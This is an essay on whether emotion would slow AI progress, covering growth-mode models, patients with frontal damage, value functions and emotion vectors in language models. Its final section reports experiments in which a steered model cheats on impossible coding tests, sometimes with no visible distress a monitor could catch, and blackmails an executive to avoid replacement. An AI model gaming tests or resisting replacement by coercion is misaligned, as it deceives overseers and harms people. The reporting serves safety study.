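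Bishop's last objection is that the only presumed case of an intelligent species creating another intelligence took some 50,000 years, which he calls "not particularly explosive". As part of this objection, he mentions Kurzweil's supposed argument about emotions, culture and tradition. He does not examine it, but says that going from 50,000 years to 100H in a short time would still be "quite a stretch". He concludes that machine intelligence will probably develop further after the first AGI, and that nobody knows whether it will do so explosively.

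### What the 50,000 years measure

The figure depends on the starting date. Bishop seems to count from the time when people began to behave much as they do now, but for nearly all of that period nobody was trying to build a thinking machine. Computer scientists began sustained work on AI in the 1950s, less than sixty years before Bishop wrote. The two starting dates give lengths of time that differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, and a single case is not enough to determine which date suits a machine that tries to improve itself.

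People also spent much of the 50,000 years developing prerequisites, including farming, writing, mathematics and electricity. A new AGI could start with the written record of this work, so in that respect tradition would save it time, contrary to the argument Bishop reported. The precedent does show that human-level intelligence is not enough for quick success when the knowledge and tools are missing. An AGI that needed new kinds of factory or instrument would face a similar but shorter delay.

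An average over 50,000 years also hides how much the pace changed. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) examined two million years of growth in world product, the value of everything people produce. He combined modern economic data with estimates based on the size of prehistoric populations, for a total of 54 data points. His preferred model fits them with three periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time.

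| Way of life | Doubling time | Start of dominance in the model | Growth rate compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times faster |

The last row describes the industrial mode alone. When Hanson wrote, the whole economy was doubling about every fifteen years, and he thought it was in the middle of a long, slow transition from farming.

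At the foraging rate, world product would have grown by only about 14 per cent over the first 43,000 of Bishop's 50,000 years. The growth rate then rose more than a hundredfold, and later did so again. Someone extrapolating from the foraging rate would have predicted neither increase, so slow growth in the past is weak evidence against much faster growth later.

People kept their emotions through both changes. Hanson tentatively suggests that the industrial mode may come from a new way of spreading knowledge. Farmers' seeds and tools passed from place to place, while scientists exchange findings through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals doubled about every fifteen years from 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. If Hanson is right, tradition sped growth up, because people got better at passing on and adding to what they knew.

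### Extrapolating from three periods

Hanson also calculates that if the next mode sped up growth over industry by the same factor as an earlier mode did over its predecessor, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He gets this range by dividing 6.3 years by three past ratios. Two are in the table. The third, about 150, compares foraging with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Hanson concedes that brain size isn't directly comparable with world product, so the forecast of economic growth rests on two ratios.

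The narrow range comes from the choice of model. Hanson's other model, a sum of four exponential curves, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, but its estimates for the next doubling time run from about 18 days to four years. His estimates of when a new mode would arrive are even less precise. One method, applied to the preferred model, gives 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote, or 2072 with the brain data.

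Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four curves forecast that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model forecast 22-fold, because it dated the arrival of industry forty years later than the fit to all the data did. The preferred model also implies that by 2020 the economy should have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years, but world product took nineteen years to double after 2000. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that a naive extrapolation of the long-run trend implies enormous growth this century, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind that trend.

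The early data are poor. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had built his own statistical model of long-run growth wrote that they are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to "hand-wavy verbal debate". It is also not certain that there were separate growth modes, since other researchers have fitted a curve on which growth accelerates continuously. When Hanson tried such a curve, it fitted less well and reached infinite world product in 2004.

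Hanson became more cautious. In the May 2000 version he wrote that, if history's pattern holds, the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. In the abstract of the December version, he wrote that the data weakly suggest a new mode might appear. Growth within each of his modes is exponential, so even doubling every two weeks would not be an explosion in the strict sense. An explosion would require one new mode after another, each arriving sooner, and he doubts that many more could follow before growth met physical limits.

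### The slowdown hypothesis

In *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, another chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti accept that people may one day build human-like machines, but expect progress to slow along the way rather than explode. They argue that researchers who simulate one part of the mind often discover that it depends on other parts nobody has simulated yet.

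Emotion is one of those parts. Plebe and Perconti write that a machine with human-like intelligence would need to experience emotions suited to the circumstances, understand metaphor and reason about morals, and would probably need some form of consciousness. This reverses the claim Bishop attributed to Kurzweil, that machines would advance rapidly because they lack emotion. If Plebe and Perconti are right, engineers would have to build emotion into machines, which would take time.

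Their mathematical model measures how far a machine falls short of the best performance on each component of intelligence. The shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks with research, so that after s years it is e^(−s/a), where a sets the pace of improvement. Meanwhile, the number of known components grows by a factor g every T years. Adding up the shortfalls gives the machine's total distance D from full intelligence. If N is the number of components and new ones appear smoothly, the average shortfall settles at

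D/N = r/(r + 1/a), with r = (ln g)/T.

In one of their examples, a is 25 years, T is 5 years and g is 1.2. After a century there are 38 components, and the average shortfall has settled at just under one half. The total keeps growing because the number of components does. D grows without limit for any g above 1, however quickly researchers improve each component, so the slowdown is an assumption of the model rather than a result. Plebe and Perconti also try a version in which later components matter less and appear less often. In that version, the distance stays near 1 for the whole century.

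D grows because the list of components gets longer, even though machines improve on every component already on it. Plebe and Perconti say that D is not an absolute measure, and they attribute part of the slowdown to a broader idea of what intelligence is. The new components all matter to someone who wants a machine that is like a person in every way, but someone who wants a machine that does AI research can ignore those that make no difference to research. Whether emotion can be ignored depends on what it does for human researchers, which the model doesn't include.

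The supporting history has a similar weakness. Plebe and Perconti trace how the study of artificial vision branched into thirteen fields between 1973 and 2007, including motion, colour and face recognition. They include only simulations that follow known brain processes, and admit that their choice of fields is largely subjective. Engineers did not have to follow that route. Elsewhere in the volume, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber cites his group's neural networks for recognising handwriting and traffic signs, which learned from labelled examples without a separate model of each brain area. The philosopher Aaron Sloman replies that such recognition tests may have little to do with human or animal intelligence. His objection is fair if the goal is to reproduce a mind, but weaker if the goal is a machine that does a particular kind of work.

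Plebe and Perconti anticipate the objection that an intelligence explosion needs only machines that can design machines. They reply that, as of 2012, no artificial system could design a new algorithm. This is out of date. In 2022, for example, DeepMind's AlphaTensor program found new algorithms for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks use in their calculations.

In a response published with the chapter, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that history shows a speedup rather than a slowdown. Evolution took more than 500 million years to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and only a few million more to get from there to people, although the pressure of natural selection was roughly constant. Brain size increased fourfold, and what people could do increased by far more. The comparison is suggestive, but it follows one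 lineage, which Yudkowsky picked because it turned out so well. He also credits bigger brains with everything people have achieved since, though some of that came from knowledge built up over many generations.

Yudkowsky also objects that the model leaves out feedback, since improved AI systems would do some of the research themselves. He is right that a and T stay fixed however good the machines become. But if machines made all research ten times faster, researchers would discover missing components ten times sooner and improve known ones ten times faster. Both r and 1/a would rise tenfold, and the average shortfall would settle at the same level. For feedback to overcome the slowdown in this model, better machines would have to speed up the improvement of known components more than the discovery of new ones, or the list of components would have to run out.

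## Patients who lost emotional responses, and what machines might need instead

Plebe and Perconti's model leaves out how emotion helps people get things done. Some evidence that it helps comes from people who lost part of their emotional responses to brain damage but kept their intelligence. The best-known of them became much worse at running their life, whereas these people should have become better at it if emotion were only a burden.

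### The patient EVR

EVR was an accountant in his thirties when surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with part of both frontal lobes just above the eyes. He still scored as superior on intelligence tests, and neurological examinations found nothing else wrong. But he lost job after job, went bankrupt in a business others had advised him against, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant. Because his test results were so good, some people thought he was malingering.

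Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described EVR's case in 1985, and Damasio later called him Elliot in a popular book. Bechara, a neuroscientist who worked with Damasio at the University of Iowa, credits the case with reviving interest in such injuries. The most famous earlier case was Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character changed after an explosion drove an iron rod through his head in 1848. The Iowa group later studied many more patients with damage like EVR's.

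Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes these patients, who all have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They keep their factual knowledge, language, logic, attention and short-term memory. But they plan badly, choose unsuitable friends and business partners, and lose money and standing as a result.

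Their emotional responses have changed too. Damasio's group measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. Healthy people and people with brain damage outside the frontal lobes respond to pictures of mutilated bodies or disasters. The ventromedial patients did not, though they still responded normally to a sudden loud noise. So they had lost only the emotional response to things that are upsetting because of what they mean.

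Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a man once lent money to a business partner and lost it. His ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of deal and the sick feeling that followed. When a similar deal comes up, the link revives the feeling, either by changing the state of his body or by activating the brain areas that would register such a change. The feeling marks the deal as bad before he has thought it through. He may notice it as a hunch, or it may influence him without his noticing.

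Markers save time by reducing the number of options a person has to reason about. Ten options with five possible outcomes each give 50 outcomes to weigh. If markers rule out eight options at once, only ten outcomes are left. Without markers, Damasio writes, the options become "virtually equalized", and the person has to reason through all of them, which is slow and error-prone. On this account, emotion speeds up thought, which is the opposite of the claim Bishop reported.

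### The Iowa Gambling Task

These patients passed the standard laboratory tests, so Damasio's group needed a test they would fail. In 1994 the group published a card game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the payoffs in advance, or that the game ends after 100 cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reproduces the original payoff schedule, which works out as follows over the first ten cards of each deck.

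| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Players therefore lose $25 a card on average from decks A and B, and gain $25 a card from C and D. At that rate, someone who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the game, more than the loan.

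The group compared 44 healthy people with six ventromedial patients. The healthy players tried all the decks and gradually settled on C and D by about halfway. The patients kept drawing mainly from A and B, lost the loan and had to borrow more. Even healthy players with very good memories could not work out the exact gain or loss from each deck, so Damasio argues that players have to sense which decks are risky.

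The group also recorded skin conductance during the game. Healthy players began to sweat slightly in the few seconds before they drew from A or B, and this response grew as the game went on. They showed nothing comparable before C or D. The patients had no such response before drawing, though they responded normally after losing money.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) tested whether the body reacted before players knew which decks were bad. They stopped the game after 20 cards, then after every ten more, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. Healthy players were reporting hunches by about card 50. According to Bechara and colleagues, these players had already begun to sweat before drawing from the bad decks, and to choose better. Some of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept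 choosing them. The group concluded that without unconscious biases, knowledge "may be insufficient to ensure advantageous behavior".

### What the card game measures

Open questions such as "Tell me all you know" can miss things people know but don't think to mention. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore asked 20 students specific questions at the same points in the game. The students rated each deck, estimated how much they would win or lose with it, and named the deck they would pick if they could use only one. Another 20 students answered the original questions.

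After only 20 cards, most students in the first group could pick out one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Almost all of those who chose well could also report enough about the payoffs to explain their choice. Their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their play did, perhaps because some were still exploring or taking risks. Maia and McClelland argue that the good choices can be explained without unconscious feelings, but they do not claim that conscious knowledge caused those choices.

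Players may also have sweated in reaction to the size of the gamble, because the bad decks' results varied more. Deck B's results have a standard deviation of $375 a card, five times that of deck D. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the payoffs so that the good decks varied most. Players then sweated more before drawing from the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio's group replied that the response might signal a good feeling in one version and a bad feeling in the other. If so, a player couldn't tell from sweating alone whether to take the card.

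The order of the cards also matters. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, and the $1,250 penalty comes only with the ninth, so the deck looks good to a new player. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, reordered the cards to remove this early advantage. Maia and McClelland report that ventromedial patients then did about as well as healthy players. In an earlier test by Fellows and Farah, such patients learned normally which of two choices paid, but had trouble switching when the payoffs swapped. In another study, patients with similar damage could say that the rule had changed but still responded as before.

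These results weaken the claim that bodily feelings steer people before they know why. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it allows a marker to be conscious or unconscious, and to occur in the body or only in the brain. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a recent review, still gives both an emotional and a cognitive explanation of how players learn the game.

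The patients have a real difficulty under either explanation. If Fellows and Farah are right, the patients struggle to give up a choice that used to be rewarded. A scientist with that problem could keep using a failed method for years, even while clearly explaining why it had failed.

### A game in which fear was expensive

In 2005 members of the Iowa group helped run an experiment with the opposite result, reported in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave each participant $20 and, in each of 20 rounds, let them keep a dollar or invest it. The experimenter tossed a coin for every dollar invested, and paid $2.50 for tails and nothing for heads.

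The expected value of a bet is the average result over many repetitions:

½ × $0 + ½ × $2.50 = $1.25.

Investing therefore earns an average of 25 cents more per round than keeping the dollar. Someone who invests every time can expect to finish with $25, and has only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than the $20 they would have by never investing.

The experiment compared 19 healthy people with 15 patients who had damage in brain areas involved in emotion. Eight of the 15 had damage in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes. A third group of seven patients had damage in a frontal area that Shiv and colleagues regarded as unrelated to emotion.

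| Group | Rounds invested | After a loss | After a win | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage in emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

All three groups invested often at first. The healthy participants and the patients with damage outside the brain's emotional areas then became more cautious, especially after losing. Each coin toss was independent, so a loss gave them no reason to avoid the next bet. The patients with damage in emotional areas invested equally often whatever had just happened.

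Luck exaggerated the difference in earnings. With an expected gain of 25 cents per dollar invested, the first group could expect to finish with $24.19 and the healthy group with $22.88. That gap of $1.31 is less than half the actual $2.90, so the difference in how often the groups invested is the firmer finding.

Fear cost players money here because each loss was small and they had many rounds to make it up. Fear would have been useful if the stakes had been larger. If a player started with $20 and bet everything they had on every toss, the expected value after 20 rounds would be about $1,735. But a single head would leave them with nothing, and the chance of getting no heads in 20 tosses is about one in a million.

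The patients may have succeeded because they habitually took risks, not because they judged the odds well. Such a habit would also explain why all 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task. Shiv and colleagues tested only a version of the coin game with good odds. If the coin had paid $1.50 for tails, each investment would have lost 25 cents on average, and a player who invested as often as the patients did would have lost about $4. Shiv and colleagues point out that their players knew the odds, while players of the card game have to discover them, and that emotion may help in one situation and hurt in the other.

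Damasio saw the loss of emotional responses both help and hinder one ventromedial patient. The patient told him about driving to the laboratory on an icy road, where other drivers braked in panic and skidded, but he remembered not to brake and drove on calmly. Damasio then offered him two dates for his next appointment, and the patient compared them for nearly half an hour. Volz and Hertwig (2016) argue that the value of emotions depends on how well they fit the environment, and that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. A growth model could not represent human emotion as a fixed drag on speed, because emotion helps with some tasks and hinders others.

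### Simon's interrupts

Critics of early programs that simulated human thought complained that the programs pursued a single goal and had no emotions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, addressed both complaints in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He begins by observing that people can attend to only a few things at once. They can still pursue several goals by putting them in a queue or by looking for actions that serve several together, as a chess player does when she attacks while protecting her own pieces.

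A mind that works through a queue has to know when to leave each task. Simon lists four stopping rules. The mind can stop when it reaches the goal, when the result is good enough, when it runs out of time, or when it has tried every method it knows. He calls the last two impatience and discouragement, though a program can follow them without feeling either. A ten-minute limit on finding a restaurant would have helped EVR.

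In Simon's view, none of this requires emotion until some goals have deadlines. Someone who crosses a road while thinking about a chess problem can't finish the problem before dealing with an approaching car. Part of the mind has to keep watch and be able to interrupt the rest. Simon argues that emotion does this in people. A loud noise, hunger or a worrying memory interrupts what they are doing and gives them a new goal. The interruption usually helps, but a stimulus that keeps interrupting can prevent an organized response to the danger.

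With practice, people need fewer interruptions. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced one can talk while riding. Simon expects emotion to fade similarly when situations become familiar. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a fuller theory of emotion from this line of work.

Simon's argument about deadlines applies to any system that can do only a few things at once, although he wrote that his subject was human behaviour, not what computers could do. Computers have had interrupts since the 1950s. When someone presses a key, the processor sets aside its current task, handles the keypress and then resumes the task. An AI system that trains other AI systems could use a similar arrangement. If a week-long training run starts to go wrong on the first day, a monitoring program could stop it then and save six days of computing.

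A laboratory can also divide the work among copies of an AI system, with one keeping watch while a thousand others carry on. A person has only one stream of attention, which the alarm has to interrupt. So machines need this function of emotion, but engineers can provide it fairly easily. It deals with urgent events, though, and many failing projects stop making progress without ever producing one.

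### Sutskever's comparison

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested how machines might judge unfinished work. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after "a stroke or an accident". The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name him, but the story resembles that of EVR, whose brain damage came from a tumour and the operation to remove it.

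Sutskever thought the case suggested that emotions, partly fixed by evolution, shape people's sense of whether they are doing well or badly. He said the counterpart in machine learning would be "some kind of a value function thing", though he did not think there was a great analogy. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the case, that evolved minds are robust, because so much still worked after the patient lost his emotions.

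One patient is weak evidence for either view. EVR attracted attention because he made bad decisions, and Damasio's group admitted patients with ventromedial damage to its skin-conductance study only if they also made bad decisions in daily life. The study therefore excluded people who had the same damage but no such trouble. These patients still react to loud noises and to losing money, so they retain some emotion, contrary to what Sutskever's version implies. The tissue that surgeons removed from EVR may also have several functions, so his emotional loss may not have caused all his difficulties.

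Larger studies help with some of these problems. Glascher et al. (2012) compared test scores with the location of damage in 344 people, 165 of whom had frontal damage. Damage to one set of frontal areas, including the ventromedial cortex, was associated with poor decisions about value, while damage to another set was associated with poor control of attention and responses. These results support the idea that the brain judges value partly separately from its other functions, but they don't show that it needs feelings to do so.

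Even a perfect study of patients would not show whether machines need emotion. The patients' brains developed with emotion and then lost part of it, whereas engineers can design a system to work without it from the start.

### A task with 100 steps

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned reward. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 for failure, the value V is the chance of success from the current step. A chess player who blunders away her queen knows that V, her chance of winning, has fallen without playing on until she loses.

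Suppose a program writes software in 100 steps and gets a reward of 1 if the software works. About half of its attempts succeed. On one attempt, it makes a single serious mistake, at step 40, and the software fails.

Without a value function, the program can learn nothing until the end. A simple training method then subtracts the usual average reward of 0.5 from the reward of 0, and gives every step the same signal, −0.5. This makes the 99 good steps less likely in future, along with the bad one. Over many attempts, the good steps also appear in successes, which makes them more likely again, so the program learns, but slowly.

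With an accurate value function, the signal for each step is the change in value that it brings about:

signal = V after the step − V before the step.

If V starts at 0.5, rises slowly to 0.6 by step 39 and drops to 0.1 at step 40, the mistake gets a signal of −0.5, while the other steps get signals close to zero. The program can also stop at step 40 and skip the remaining 60 steps.

How many steps a value function saves depends on how often the program goes wrong. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step is right with probability p, any wrong step ruins the attempt, and the program does not improve between attempts. An attempt succeeds with probability p^100, so a program that always works to the end takes 100/p^100 steps on average to succeed once. A perfect value function would let it notice each wrong step and redo it immediately, which takes only 100/p steps on average.

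| Chance that a step is right | Steps without a value function | Steps with a perfect one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 273 | 101 | 2.7 |
| 95% | about 16,900 | 105 | 160 |
| 90% | about 3.8 million | 111 | 34,000 |

Sutskever told Patel that anything you can do with a value function "you can do without, just more slowly". So a value function isn't essential, but the speedup it gives varies, shrinking as the program becomes more skilled and growing with the length of the task. Without one, a program that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would need about 23,000 attempts to complete a task of 1,000 steps. Real programs can often repair their mistakes later, and real value functions are imperfect, so the actual savings would be smaller than this example suggests.

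### How language models manage

Developers of language models have made a lot of progress without separate value functions, which Sutskever said "don't play a very prominent role" in current practice. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, by having it answer each question several times and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. This comparison shows whether an answer was better than usual, but the method doesn't estimate how well an unfinished answer is going.

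Patel mentioned a reason DeepSeek might have had for this. A model can start with the wrong idea, notice the problem and go back, so an unfinished answer may reveal little about the final one. Sutskever replied that learning such estimates might be difficult but was well within reach of neural networks. He expected developers to use value functions if they were not already doing so.

Some models were trained with value functions. In April 2025 researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported that a training method with a value function had brought a model to 60 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition. The company's earlier method, which had no value function, had brought the same starting model to 50 per cent. The new method included other changes too, so the value function may not account for the whole gain. The leading American companies publish little about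 how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell how far the models of 2026 depend on value functions.

A model may also judge its own progress without a separate component. Patel asked whether this ability could come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly human text. Sutskever thought this was possible but not obvious. People do say in writing when they think an argument has failed, so a model could learn to recognise the signs from them. Patel also pointed out that developers already use language models to grade other models' work. Such a grader would serve as a value function if it could assess unfinished work.

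Machines don't have to judge unfinished work the way people do. People rely on emotions, which can carry over into situations where they don't belong. Healthy players in the investment game became less willing to bet after losing a toss, and Sutskever mentions hunger, which is a poor guide when food is plentiful. A value function trained on enough coin tosses would value each bet at $1.25, regardless of the last result.

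Human emotions work in a wider range of situations than machine value functions do. Sutskever suspects that emotions are so widely useful because they are simple, and he says a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours because she can sense how badly she is driving. A value function trained on short programming tasks might be useless in a year-long research project. If engineers could build one that matched people's range as well as their accuracy, the machine would have a substitute for what EVR lost, whether or not it felt anything.

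## Emotion-like states in language models

Engineers add value functions on purpose. Language models also have internal states that resemble emotions. Nobody designed these states, and they come largely from human text. So these machines do not start out free of the burden Bishop described.

### Learning emotion from text

Feelings affect what people write, so a language model predicts human text better in pre-training if it recognizes them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the company's research, notes that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. A model that recognizes the anger in the first line of a complaint is more likely to predict the rest correctly. For the same reason, models probably also represent hunger and tiredness, although they have no body.

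Developers then train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, which Anthropic calls Claude. They can specify that the assistant should be helpful and honest, but not how it should respond in every situation. Anthropic suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people, like a method actor whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. For example, developers may not have trained the assistant to respond to its seventh failed attempt at a program, but human writing describes many people who have failed that often, and they are usually unhappy.

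### Finding the emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the full study behind that summary. As a model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). One can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction, or vector.

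The researchers chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For every word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories in all. In each one a character felt the emotion, but the instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations. If m_e is the average for stories about emotion e, and m is the average over all the emotions, the vector for that emotion is

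v_e = m_e − m.

Subtracting m removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation they found in emotionally neutral dialogues.

A vector made this way might respond only to certain vocabulary. To check, the researchers changed a single digit in a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted more. The change turned an ordinary dose of 1,000 mg into a dangerous 8,000 mg. Just before the model's reply, the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose, although the user sounded equally happy in both.

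The vectors also form a pattern familiar from psychology. They differ most along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. Another dimension, from quiet to intense emotions, correlates with people's ratings at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since the emotion words alone might show a similar structure.

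*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on the base version of Google's Gemma-2-27b, which has been pre-trained but not trained as an assistant. The main dimension accounted for 26.7 per cent of the variation between vectors, almost the same as in Claude. The match for intensity appeared only with all 171 emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell does not count it as a replication. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that it does not simply detect the word. The results suggest that pre-training is enough to produce the structure. However, Claude wrote the stories for both studies, so some of the similarity may reflect how Claude portrays emotion.

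Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant. Emotion-vector activity in the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The later training made "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" less active. Most of the assistant's range of emotions therefore seems to come from pre-training, while later training adjusts how strongly each emotion is activated.

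### Strengthening and weakening emotions

An emotion vector may be active during a behaviour without causing it. To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to the model's activations as it worked, a technique known as steering. At a strength of +0.05, the added vector is 5 per cent as long as the model's typical activations in that layer. A negative strength subtracts the vector.

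In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would then choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

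The coding experiment is more relevant to research. The model received seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. Python's built-in function took about 0.0005 seconds to add 100,000 numbers, five times the limit. But the numbers in the tests were evenly spaced, and a formula gives the total of such a list almost instantly. A program that checked a few numbers and then applied the formula would pass the tests, but it could return wrong totals for other lists.

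In a typical case of cheating, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed and was highly active when the model considered the formula. It subsided after the tests passed. Steering changed how often the model cheated across the seven tasks.

| Vector | Cheating at strength −0.1 | Cheating at strength +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

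The model cheated on the list task 30 per cent of the time without steering. Steering it toward "desperate" or away from "calm" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100 per cent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to zero.

When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before it cheated. When they added "desperate", it sometimes cheated methodically, with no sign of emotion in the text. A supervisor who checked the model's reasoning for signs of distress would have missed those cases.

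Since the tasks were impossible, the experiment measures how the model fails, not whether desperation makes it worse at problems it could solve. False successes still slow research, because somebody has to find them before other work builds on them. Suppose a laboratory gives a model 1,000 tasks and 50 of them turn out to be impossible. Cheating on 5 per cent of those would produce two or three false successes, and cheating on 70 per cent would produce 35.

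In another experiment, the model played an email assistant at a company that was about to replace it, and it learned from the emails that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final version was too likely to recognise that it was being tested. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. This rose to 72 per cent when the researchers steered it towards "desperate" and 66 per cent when they steered it away from "calm". Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced the rate to zero.

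Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but when a lot was added, the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, and the model then wrote with confidence and few moral doubts. An engineer who removed every unpleasant emotion might therefore remove a useful restraint.

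The researchers also tested how the model replied to people with implausible beliefs, such as a painter who thought their pictures predicted disasters. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more likely to tell such people what they wanted to hear, while subtracting them made it harsher. A calmer AI research assistant might therefore cheat less on its tests but agree more readily with a colleague's bad idea.

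### Whether these states work as emotions do

Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they leave open whether any AI system could.

The vectors may represent what emotion words mean, or how characters feel, rather than the model's own emotions, just as a novelist can keep track of a character's panic without panicking. Some of the results fit this reading. The same vectors respond to the feelings of the user, the assistant and people in stories. They also follow the emotion that matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing sign of one. But a language model can use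 the earlier text each time it produces a new word, so it may not need to store a mood.

Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the model does its work by writing the assistant's part, so whatever guides the character also guides the work. The steering experiments support this view. The model differs from a novelist, who can imagine a desperate accountant without falsifying her own tax return, because a model writing as a desperate programmer produces the actual program.

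*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) sets a higher standard, arguing that biological emotions interpret a situation in its context and then reorganize processing across many systems. Fear, for instance, changes attention, memory and muscles all at once. On this view, Anthropic's study covers only a fragment of what emotions do, because it treats them as ways of sorting situations and shaping outputs. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) focuses on whether the dimension from unpleasant to pleasant functions as valence, the positive or negative side of an emotion. The correlation with human ratings can't settle that, since a map of word meanings could produce the same correlation.

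These objections matter less for the speed of research than for the question of what the states are, because cheating slows research equally whatever they are. The objections do matter if the states are supposed to supply what EVR lost, a sense that a plan is going badly. The "desperate" vector becomes more active as a program keeps failing its tests, so the model already has a possible warning signal. But strengthening the vector in the experiment led to more cheating, when the useful response was to report that the task was impossible. The steering results also don't show whether a model without this signal would take longer to give up on a bad approach.

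### Panic during a game of Pokémon

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes an emotion-like state in a much longer task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing Pokémon Blue, a game in which the player trains a team of creatures to fight. When the team's health ran low, the model repeatedly wrote in its thoughts that it had to heal the team or escape at once. Google's researchers call this simulated "panic" and write that it seemed to accompany visibly worse reasoning. For stretches of the game, the model stopped using its pathfinder, a separately prompted copy of Gemini that planned routes. People who watched the game online learned to spot these episodes.

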